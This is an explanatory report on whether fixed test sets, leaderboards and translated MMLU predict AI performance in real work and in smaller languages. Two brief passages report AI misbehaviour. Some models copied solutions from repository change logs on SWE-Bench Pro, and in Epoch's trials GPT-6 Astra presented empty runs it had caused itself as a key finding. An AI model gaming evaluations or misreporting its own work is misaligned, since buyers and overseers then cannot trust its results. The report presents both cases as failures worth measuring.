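# Fixed test sets and leaderboards as predictors of deployed AI performance in low-resource languages and changing domains

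## Test sets, leaderboards and what they are used to predict

Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write and translate. Companies sell hundreds of versions, and a hospital or law office can rarely try more than a few, so buyers look at test scores. Those scores usually come from a fixed test set, or "static benchmark", which is a set of questions with stored answers that stays the same for every model. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on one or more tests, or by users' votes.

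Buyers care about deployed performance, meaning how well a system does with its real users, inputs, language and current rules. The test score is a proxy for this. Its proxy validity is the degree to which it leads to the same conclusions as a measure of deployed performance, and finding that out requires measuring the same models both ways. The comparison matters most where use differs most from the test. Most tests are in English, but people also use the models in languages such as Igbo and Icelandic, and in fields such as law and medicine, where the right answer changes over time.

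### How exam questions become a ranking

MMLU, for years one of the standard tests, is a good example of how fixed test sets are built. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had students collect 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The scored portion has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in every subject.

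Each question has four options, one of which is marked as the correct, or gold, answer. The evaluator gives the model a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject, up to five solved examples, and then the new question followed by "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the evaluator counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. The score is the percentage of answers that match the gold answers. Random guessing scores 25% on average. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of human test-takers where exam statistics existed and an educated guess where they did not.

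Some test designers chose multiple choice because written answers are hard to mark. Many newer tests ask for written answers and use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

A leaderboard based on a test ranks many models by their scores on the same questions, run under the same conditions. The firm Artificial Analysis does this for more than a dozen tests and publishes an overall index beside the separate scores. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that its page listed 548 configurations on 6 July 2026, each being one model at one reasoning-effort setting. Zhu notes that such rankings inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise. Epoch AI, a research group, fits the scores from many tests onto one scale so that it can compare models released years apart, because any single test would be too hard for the older model or too easy for the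 newer one. Other leaderboards have no set questions and rank models by the votes of users who compare two answers.

### Level, order and the pass mark

A buyer may want to know how good a model is in absolute terms (its level), for instance to work out how many staff must check its answers. A buyer who has already decided to purchase a model may only need to know which one is better (the order). A clinic may only need to know whether a model meets a minimum standard the clinic set in advance.

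A test can rank models correctly and still be wrong about how well each one will perform in use. If every model does twelve points worse in use than on the test, the ranking holds, but a model that scored 85% on the test drops to 73%, below a required 80%. An average score can also hide large differences between subjects. GPT-3, OpenAI's strongest model in 2020, scored 43.9% overall on MMLU, but 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, which is about what guessing would score. The overall score would have been little use to someone choosing a model to tutor chemistry.

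Researchers use a rank correlation to measure how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It ranges from 1, when the rankings are identical, to -1, when one is the reverse of the other.

Kendall's tau counts pairs. Say five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a leaderboard and come out 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in use. Five models make ten pairs. The two rankings agree on which model is better in eight of them and disagree in two, the top pair and the bottom pair. Tau is the agreements minus the disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

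tau = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

Spearman's rho works from how far each model moved. Here four models moved by one place and one stayed put, so the squared moves add up to 4. With n models the formula is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared moves) / (n × (n² − 1)), which gives:

rho = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

The same pair of rankings can give a Kendall's tau of 0.6 and a Spearman's rho of 0.8, so a tau from one study can't be compared directly with a rho from another.

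Neither number shows where the disagreements fall. In the example, the leaderboard's winner came second in use, a small loss for whoever bought it. Had it come third, with the second and third models each moving up a place, two pairs would still be reversed and tau would still be 0.6. Five models are also so few that chance could produce this much agreement. Of their 120 possible orders, 14 give a tau of 0.6 or more, so a random order would agree this well about 12% of the time. Tau also depends heavily on which models are included. Adding five obsolete models that rank below the others, in the same order in both rankings, would raise it to 0.91, although nothing would have changed among the five candidates a buyer would consider.

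### How much of a score is luck

A different set of questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. The usual margin for this sampling error, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. For a model that gets 70% right, the margin is about 9 points either way on a test of 100 questions and 1.7 points on a test of 2,800. On the whole of MMLU it is under one point. On a single MMLU subject with the minimum of 100 questions it is 9 points again, which is worth remembering when a vendor quotes the score for one specialty. The gap between two models is shakier than either score: on 100 questions the margin for the gap is roughly 13 points if the models' mistakes are unrelated, and less if they stumble over the same questions.

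The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its generalized accuracy, which is its accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in accuracy on the test while their generalized accuracy remains too uncertain to rank them. Buyers nearly always want to know generalized accuracy. MMLU's questions came from free material on the web, which is not a random sample of the questions a law office receives, so the formula gives only the minimum uncertainty.

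Tests are usually small in low-resource languages, those with little digital text, few tools and few tests. Global PIQA, which covers everyday physical common sense in more than 100 languages, has only 100 questions per language. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (Sedova, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) used it to score checkpoints, copies of small models saved at intervals during training. Between one checkpoint and the next, the Igbo score moved by up to 16 points, the Yoruba score by up to 10 and the Amharic score by up to 6, while scores on German tests moved by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Some of the movement may be real, since the model does change between checkpoints. But with 1.3-billion-parameter models, the four training methods that the paper compares scored between 69% and 72% on the Igbo questions, which is too close to tell them apart on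 a test where scores move by up to 16 points between checkpoints.

### Four ways a score fails to carry over

Adding questions would reduce the sampling error but not correct the failures described below, which bias a score in one direction however long the test is.

The best-known problem with fixed test sets is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on the answers can score well on the test and then do worse on a customer's own documents. MMLU is vulnerable because its questions came from public websites and its makers then put the whole test online. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) consider contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They cite the significantly worse results models got when researchers wrote new questions like those in GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics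 problems. The standard defence is a held-out split, a part of the test that its makers never publish, so that models cannot train on it. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026), NIST announced a programme in July that tests models only on data their developers cannot see.

A test may also measure something other than its label. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and compared how the tests ranked them. One item in BBQ, a test of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that one cannot tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that merely reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ tracked scores on reasoning tests more closely than scores on other bias tests. Developers who report a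 single bias score for a new commercial model often report this one. Two tests that both used an LLM judge were also more likely to rank models similarly than two tests on the same subject.

A test may be native, meaning written in the language it tests, or translated, usually from English. MMLU now has translations ranging from Yoruba to the Nordic languages. Translation can introduce wording errors, especially in morphologically rich languages such as Icelandic, Turkish and Finnish, which mark much of their grammar by changing the forms of words. A translated MMLU also keeps the content of an American syllabus. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares test results with human judgements and reports a correlation of 0.68 for localised tests and 0.47 for translated ones. That contrast rests largely on Chinese, which has plenty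 of text and tests, so it is weak evidence about low-resource languages such as Igbo. Science and mathematics tests correlated with human judgements at 0.70 to 0.85 across languages, but a reading-comprehension test at only 0.11 to 0.30.

Domain drift is change in a field's rules or facts that makes a test's gold answers out of date. It can reverse the ranking of models as well as make their scores less precise. For example, if a test on Thai statutes is not updated after an amendment, a model that answers according to the new law will score lower on the affected questions than one that still answers according to the old law.

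Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers from the leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences of 2018 to 2024, each presenting a new or substantially changed test. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others cannot tell whether a difference in scores is real or due to chance. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the test measured what its makers claimed. Fewer than one in ten tests used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of papers compared the test with a more realistic setting, which is the comparison a buyer would most like to see.

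These counts reflect what authors reported, and a test may be sound even if its paper doesn't discuss validity. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without a conference paper. When reviewers coded 46 of the papers a second time, their agreement, corrected for chance, was a moderate 0.52 out of 1. Still, the 16.0% is hard to attribute to these limitations alone.

### Why fixed tests often rank models well anyway

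Bean and colleagues use "validity" to mean whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A buyer needs less than that, because a test of the wrong ability will still pick the right model if the models that do well on it also do well at what the buyer needs. To a surprising degree, they do.

People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others. In 1904, Charles Spearman explained this by a general factor, one underlying ability that affects performance on all the tests. Language models show a similar pattern. Among the 96 configurations in Zhu's data with scores on all twelve tests he studied, every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average rho of 0.79. Factor analysis, a method for finding hidden quantities behind such correlations, gave a first factor that accounted for 74.5% of the variance the tests share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of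 LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the total variance across ten tests and 156 models. Its data also come from Artificial Analysis, so the two results are hardly independent. Epoch AI found a median rho of 0.73 between tests in its own collection, with 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

Part of this agreement arises because newer models beat older ones at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that tests spanning many years of models will agree for that reason alone, as in the worked example with its five obsolete entrants. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in his first factor. After he adjusted for date, the factor's share fell by 14.9 points but remained well above half.

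One factor does not fully explain benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a smaller second dimension, jokingly named after Anthropic's Claude models. Zhu's best-fitting methods predicted a model's score on an unseen test slightly better from several factors than from one. The pattern holds only for capability tests. Desai and colleagues found that tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning rank models almost interchangeably, whereas tests of refusal or bias often disagree with other tests labelled as measuring the same thing.

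These figures only compare tests with one another, not with performance in use. The closest classic experiment on whether a ranking holds on new data comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and for most of the 2010s the field measured its progress on one fixed set of them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second set of 10,000 pictures using the original method. They took pictures from the same photo site and a similar period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. They then tested more than sixty existing models on the new set.

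Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than the sampling error of about one point, but the models' ranking barely changed. A buyer who required 75% accuracy would have found at least thirty models that passed on the old images and none that passed on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the drop did not come from years of competition fitting the models to the old test. If it had, later models would have had the most tuning and should have lost the most, but they lost less. Each point gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. They attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures. As a check, they drew three test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying how readily the workers had recognised the pictures. On the easiest set the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test, and on the set that matched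 the original most closely, 11.8 points lower. The researchers could not exclude a form of tuning that lowers every model's score on new pictures by the same amount.

The change was also very mild, since the task and the kind of photograph stayed the same. Even so, the model that had ranked first came third on the new pictures, and the one that had ranked fourth came first, both scoring 72.2%.

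## English-language software and office work: leaderboard scores against real tasks

Fixed tests are most likely to predict deployed performance when the work is in English. Models have seen more text in English than in any other language, and test makers can take tasks from people's jobs. Translation or an amended law can't explain a misleading score in this setting.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of AI programming ability for about eighteen months. It grew out of SWE-bench, a 2023 collection of real bug reports and feature requests from twelve open-source Python projects on GitHub. Programmers had already resolved each one. The model receives the text of the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the report. The evaluator then runs two sets of automatic checks that the model never sees. The first set fails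 on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, and catches changes that break something else. A model gets credit for a task only if every check passes.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because their descriptions were too vague or their checks passed or failed depending on the computer's setup. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented the smaller set as a more reliable measure of how well models solve real software problems. AI developers then put the score in their launch announcements. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside test scores had become a routine part of choosing a model.

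By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

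In 49 of the 82 tasks, the checks required a detail that the description never mentioned. One task asks for a fix to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The checks look for a function named `get_annotation`, the name the original programmer chose, so a model that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails. In 26 more, the checks covered behaviour that the description didn't ask for. For one of these, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the checks cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

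The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole test. A model with no inside knowledge that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%, and the best model was already at 80.9%. A lead of a point or two that close to the limit is very weak evidence of which model is the better programmer. The audit also skipped the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, where one would expect the opposite fault, checks so loose that a wrong fix passes.

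OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter that the description doesn't call for, and the model's written reasoning gave the approximate version of Django that introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task, over fifteen turns each, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce some of the material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a fix when given little more than the task's identification number. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions, a second model checked that its questions had not revealed too much. OpenAI gives examples but no count of contaminated tasks, so it is hard to say how much memorization raised the scores.

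Faulty checks lower every model's score but leave the ranking roughly unchanged, while contamination can change the ranking because it raises scores by an amount that depends on what each developer trained on. OpenAI concluded that gains on the test no longer reflected real improvement in software development, and it stopped reporting the scores on 23 February 2026. The conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence, since the audit compared the test with engineers' opinions of its tasks and did not compare the models' ranking with their performance on new programming work. As Ganhotra points out, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't rescore the models on the sound tasks alone to see whether the ranking changes.

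### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI's contamination check had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

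Within eight months the top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited this test as well, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined them, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 to be broken. Software engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the test. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July 2026. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already removed the test from its rankings because some models were copying solutions from the projects' logs of past changes.

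A model that scored 80.3% on a test in which 30% of the tasks are broken must have passed some of the broken ones. It failed 144 tasks, so even on the lower count of 200 broken tasks, it passed at least 56 of them. Some broken tasks had checks so loose that an incomplete fix would pass, but the agents' review found only about 30 of these. The model therefore passed at least 26 tasks with some other fault, such as a requirement missing from the description. It may have guessed well, remembered the answer or found it in the logs, and a buyer can't tell which from the score alone.

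Ganhotra notes that developers know about this. The announcements for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both included notes about memorised problems next to the scores in question. He wants every published leaderboard to have an audit trail that records how people reviewed the tasks, any unstated requirements in the checks, and how a model scores on the cleanest part of the test.

### Epoch AI grades its own staff's work

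Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that ever more elaborate tests are the wrong way to predict when AI can do a job. Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI his own tasks instead, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the experiment to five categories of regular work at the organisation, including graphic design and planning research projects. Staff mark the output by hand against a rubric of things they would expect from a colleague, and a model's score is the share of items it meets. Epoch would hand a task over only at 100%, so someone would still have to fix or reject work that scored 65%.

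A multiple-choice exam would be unlikely to reveal some of these failures. GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, and it limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still drew a chart too crowded to read. Models did better on coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined.

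In that round, published in October 2026, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. Their scores on fixed tests had also been close. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives their scores on Epoch's combined index as 164 and 166. The index therefore correctly predicted little difference between them.

In November the same reasoning failed. Both companies had released new versions, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these and four other models. The two new models led the index, again roughly tied, but on Epoch's own work Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. This is one pair of models, one employer and a handful of task types, graded by people with their own idea of good work. Still, a 17-point gap on a rubric like this means a lot of extra correcting, and the index would not have warned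 a buyer about it.

None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Epoch's method makes that result more likely because staff remove tasks once models master them, leaving those that models can't yet do. For example, they had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually manage it in one try, and they now partly automate that step.

A different sample of work can also produce a different winner. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and law, but found it poor at software engineering. That weakness, at least, was already visible in the fixed tests, where GPT-6 Astra had trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on the software portion of Epoch's index while leading overall. For two models this close, the score for a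 buyer's own field is probably a better guide than the total.

### Public and hidden rankings in a competition of 149 teams

AssetOpsBench tests AI agents, which are models that plan a series of steps and use software tools to carry them out, on maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers and pumps. A 2025 competition built on it drew 149 teams and used both a public leaderboard and a hidden evaluation. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports the rank correlation (Spearman's rho) between the two rankings for 20 teams in the planning track and 13 in the execution track.

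For planning, the correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69. Hidden scores averaged 11.3 points below public ones, so, as with ImageNet, scores fell but much of the ranking held. The public leaderboard was also too coarse to separate the teams properly, since the 20 teams had only eight different scores.

For execution, rho was −0.13, but with 13 teams the 95% interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. The public ranking could have been somewhat useful, useless or badly misleading. A correlation as strong as the 0.69 for planning looks unlikely, because it lies well outside the interval. Patel and colleagues call the execution result only suggestive. In their abstract, however, they state without that caution that rankings based on overall scores do not transfer to new settings, which is hard to reconcile with the planning result.

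Both rankings also come from the same family of tests. The hidden tasks are closer to deployment than the public ones only in that teams could not tune their systems to them. The paper states that it has no data connecting any of these rankings to results in a plant, such as how often operators overrule the system or how many incidents it prevents.

### Ranking by how well a rank carries over

Patel and colleagues propose that leaderboards rank systems by predictive validity instead of average score. They define predictive validity as the correlation between rank on the published tasks and rank on new ones. They describe three ways of getting new tasks, each further from the original test than the last. The first is to hold back a random part of the existing test. The second is to rank systems on some types of equipment and test them on another, such as chillers and then hydraulic pumps.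 The third and hardest is to keep the task but change the wording, by paraphrasing a request, renaming a machine or adding irrelevant detail.

Changes like these can shift scores a lot. In a related test that the paper summarises, the pass rate was 84.1% on bearings and 42.7% on motors, although the tasks had the same format. The pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were worded as loosely as an operator's might be.

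A correlation describes a whole group of systems, so it can't by itself give one system a place in a ranking. The paper's score for a single system is

PV = α × (average score) − β × (spread of its rank across the new tasks) − γ × (spread of its scores across individual tasks)

An erratic system loses points even if its average is high. The weights α, β and γ have not yet been set. They would be chosen so that the resulting ranking best matches the ranking on unfamiliar equipment and reworded tasks.

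They have not run the experiment. They have, however, committed themselves to publishing their position as refuted if a controlled study fails to show the following:

- The rank correlation between published and new tasks is below 0.85 for at least two of the three kinds of new task.
- In at least 10% of random splits, systems from the top three drop out of the top five on new tasks.
- Systems with higher averages tend to be less stable, with a correlation above 0.2.
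- The top ten by predictive validity and the top ten by average score have an overlap below 0.85, counted as the systems on both lists divided by the systems on either.

Critics of leaderboards rarely say in advance what would prove them wrong, and it is welcome when they do. The bar is low, though. If the two top tens differ by one system, nine systems are on both lists and eleven are on at least one, which gives an overlap of 0.82 and satisfies the last condition. The second could be met by chance where the leading systems are nearly equal. Only the third requires a result that one wouldn't expect from ordinary noise among close competitors. A position could meet the other three and its ranking might still be little more useful to a plant manager than the old one.

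### The case for keeping fixed tests

Benchmarks can be defended despite these failures. An overall score is meant for comparing models, and Patel and colleagues grant that it is a useful summary for that purpose. Hand-grading takes far more work than running a standard test, and few buyers could do it for every new release. Members of Epoch AI's benchmarking team also argue in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that models reaching the top of a test is less alarming than it seems, and that AI can speed up the creation of new tests. The audit of SWE-Bench Pro supports the second claim, since AI agents found most of the faults the engineers did.

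The best evidence here is the Remote Labor Index, a fixed set of real projects from online freelance platforms. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI made it to see whether skill on ordinary tests carried over to paid work. They count a project as automated if the result meets a professional's standard. Tech Brew (2025) reported that when the index came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of the projects, though agents had already mastered many tests of coding and basic office tasks. HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* put the best result at under 5% in mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5.

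A test with fixed tasks can therefore show that models perform poorly, register a large improvement, and separate the leading models by a wide margin. This is evidence against fixed tasks being the root problem. SWE-bench Verified also used real work, and its problems were faulty automatic marking and public answers. Scores on the freelance projects rose so steeply, from under 5% to 41.3% in a few months, that the projects are worth auditing too.

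Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this test and two similar ones to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could take over a whole job. Epoch's results fit that view. If Epoch counted only finished work that met its standard for employees, all six models in its November test would score zero. On one task, the analysis of a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

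## Five Nordic and Baltic languages: translated MMLU against local exams

Tests built from real work are scarce outside English. For smaller languages, developers more often machine-translate MMLU, which costs far less than writing thousands of new questions. A model's published score in Estonian or Lithuanian therefore often comes from translated American exam questions.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, examined whether a model's score on translated MMLU can stand in for its score on a native test. They ran 29 models on MMLU questions translated with DeepL into Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian, about 2,800 per language. They then ran the same models on tests written in those languages, which gave seven pairings of a local test with translated MMLU.

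The study compares pairs of fixed tests, so it measures whether one can replace the other, not how the models perform in use. Estonian exam scores have at least a partial link to users' opinions. Lillepalu and Alumäe (2025) found in *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* that scores on Estonian school exams correlated at 0.86 with people's ratings of 12 models' answers to open questions.

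### The local tests

Exam-ET, one of the seven tests, has 1,614 of Lillepalu and Alumäe's exam questions. They come from official exams set between 2003 and 2024 in the sciences, history, geography, civics and Estonian as a second language. One asks whether identical twins are of the same sex, of different sexes or either, and an American pupil would learn the same answer.

Skolprov, a Swedish test, is closer still to MMLU. Of its 545 questions, 340 come from licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists, 125 from a mathematics and physics test, and 80 from the university entrance exam. MMLU also has medical licensing questions, but from American exams. INCLUDE, a multilingual collection of exam questions gathered in their original languages, supplies 534 questions in Lithuanian and 224 in Estonian.

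The Norwegian test takes 3,600 questions from quizzes by NRK, the public broadcaster. *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian* (2025) gives an example from a quiz on northern expressions, which asks whether "læsta" means friends, reading material, peace and quiet, or woollen socks. *NorEval* (2025) gives the answer as woollen socks.

The Danish test has 668 questions from the citizenship and permanent residence exams of 2016 to 2023, collected in Nielsen's *danish-citizen-tests*. One question is whether a judge may wear religious symbols in a Danish courtroom (no). Five of the citizenship exam's 45 questions are about the previous six months' news, according to Studieskolen's *Indfødsretsprøven*, a page for people preparing for the exam, so some gold answers from 2016 may be out of date.

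SwedishFacts (Kunz, 2025, *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge*) has 1,292 questions without answer options. Two student assistants wrote the questions, which cover Swedish sports events and the guest hosts of a long-running radio programme. One easy question is which singing competition Tusse Chiza represented Sweden in (Eurovision). A hard one is what brand of bicycle Stig Johansson rides at Vätternrundan, a long-distance race (Husqvarna).

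### Which questions depend on culture

Thellmann and colleagues described how local each test is using a division that Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) developed for MMLU in *Global MMLU*. At least three people reviewed each of 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from every subject. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its reviewers thought that answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect, and as neutral otherwise.

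By this rule, 28% of the sample was culturally sensitive, including 68% of the humanities questions but only about 3% of the science and mathematics questions. Among questions that required geographic knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Most of those that required cultural knowledge concerned the United States, so a "culturally sensitive" MMLU question in Estonian usually tests knowledge of America.

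Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models on each part of the sample and compared the results with the ranking on the full sample. An average of 5.7 models per language changed places on the sensitive questions, against 3.4 on the neutral ones, and they concluded that translated MMLU distorts rankings. Some of that difference arises because neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the full ranking. Thellmann and colleagues drew equal numbers of sensitive and neutral questions from their translated MMLU and compared the two rankings directly. Kendall's tau was between 0.91 and 0.94 in every language. They had a wider range of models, which makes agreement more likely, but the split seems to matter little for ordering models on MMLU.

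GPT-5.2 labeled every question in the local tests as neutral or sensitive. On a sample of 500, it agreed with the majority of three native-speaking annotators 90.6% of the time. It mislabeled neutral questions as sensitive more often than the reverse, so the shares of sensitive questions below may be slightly too high.

### How far the rankings agree

| Local test | Questions | Culturally sensitive | Kendall's tau with translated MMLU | Models shared in top five | Models shared in top three |
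|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 545 | 14% | 0.89 | 5 | 1 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 534 | 69% | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| Citizenship and residence exams (Danish) | 668 | 95% | 0.82 | 3 | 1 |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 224 | 17% | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |
| SwedishFacts (Swedish) | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 | 3 | 1 |

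The 29 models form 406 pairs. The Skolprov and translated MMLU rankings have a tau of 0.89, so they disagree on roughly 22 of those pairs. For SwedishFacts, tau is 0.51, which corresponds to about 100 disagreements, but that tau is uncertain because there are so few models (95% interval 0.25 to 0.74).

The last two columns matter most to someone buying the best model. On Skolprov and on the Lithuanian exams, the five best models are also the five best on translated MMLU, but only one model is in the top three on both translated MMLU and each local exam. That is the smallest possible overlap between two top threes drawn from the same five models. Translated MMLU was therefore good for drawing up a shortlist but a poor guide to which models on it were best.

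The share of culturally sensitive questions does not explain the table well. Norwegian quizzes are 86% sensitive and agree closely with translated MMLU, while the Estonian INCLUDE questions are 17% sensitive and agree much less. The Estonian set is also by far the smallest, with 224 questions. A score of 70% on it has a margin of error of 6 points either way, enough to reorder models of similar quality. Thellmann and colleagues suggest size as a possible explanation but did not test it.

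### What the translated score adds

The wide range of model sizes makes a high tau easy to get here. The 29 models have from 360 million to 123 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and seven have 1.7 billion or fewer. If those seven rank below all the others on both tests, as is likely, the tests automatically agree on 154 of the 406 pairs of models. On the remaining 252 pairs, a tau of 0.89 would fall to about 0.82, and the 0.51 for SwedishFacts to about 0.21.

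Thellmann and colleagues therefore tried to find out whether the translated score carries information that a buyer couldn't get more simply. They call this incremental proxy validity. They first predicted each model's score on the local test from its size and its reading ability in the language:

local score = a + b × log(parameters) + c × reading score

or, in symbols, y = a + b·s + c·r. The reading score comes from Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test that exists in 122 language varieties. They then added the model's score on translated MMLU, x, in the same language:

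y = a + b·s + c·r + d·x

The coefficients a, b, c and d are chosen to best fit the 29 models. R² is the share of the variation in local scores that the equation accounts for. For Skolprov, adding the translated score raises R² from 0.856 to 0.984.

Adding any extra number to such an equation, even a random one, raises R² a little. An F-test checks whether the rise is bigger than chance would produce:

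F = (rise in R²) / ((1 − R² of the longer equation) / 25)

The 25 is the number of models minus the four coefficients. For Skolprov, F is 0.128 / (0.016 / 25) = 200. For the Danish exams it is about 5.6, and for SwedishFacts about 1.4. Chance alone gives a value above 4.2 one time in twenty. The Danish result is narrowly above that threshold, and the SwedishFacts result is below it.

| Local test | R² from size and reading | R² with translated MMLU added | Share of the remainder explained | Result |
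|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov | 0.856 | 0.984 | 89% | robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 0.890 | 0.965 | 69% | robust |
| NRK-Quiz | 0.934 | 0.975 | 62% | robust |
| Exam-ET | 0.954 | 0.979 | 53% | robust |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 0.818 | 0.877 | 32% | marginal |
| Danish exams | 0.951 | 0.960 | 18% | marginal |
| SwedishFacts | 0.353 | 0.388 | 5% | null |

The fourth column divides the rise in R² by the share of the variation that size and reading ability leave unexplained. The raw rises alone would be misleading, because the rise for SwedishFacts (0.035) is larger than the one for the Estonian school exams (0.024), but size and reading ability already explain 95% of the variation on the Estonian exams, which leaves little room for a rise.

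A pairing counted as robust only if it passed three checks. First, the F-test had to be significant. Second, the coefficient d had to stay clear of zero when the researchers redrew the 29 models at random 5,000 times. Third, d had to remain positive and significant in each of 17 further runs that left out a different family of models, such as Llama or Qwen. The Danish exams failed the third check without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models. The Estonian INCLUDE questions failed it without Qwen, and the redraws also showed that their d could have been zero. Pairings that passed the F-test but failed another check counted as marginal.

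Translated MMLU made only a marginal contribution in the Danish case because each model's size and reading score already predicted the results almost perfectly. It still ranked the models reasonably well, with a tau of 0.82.

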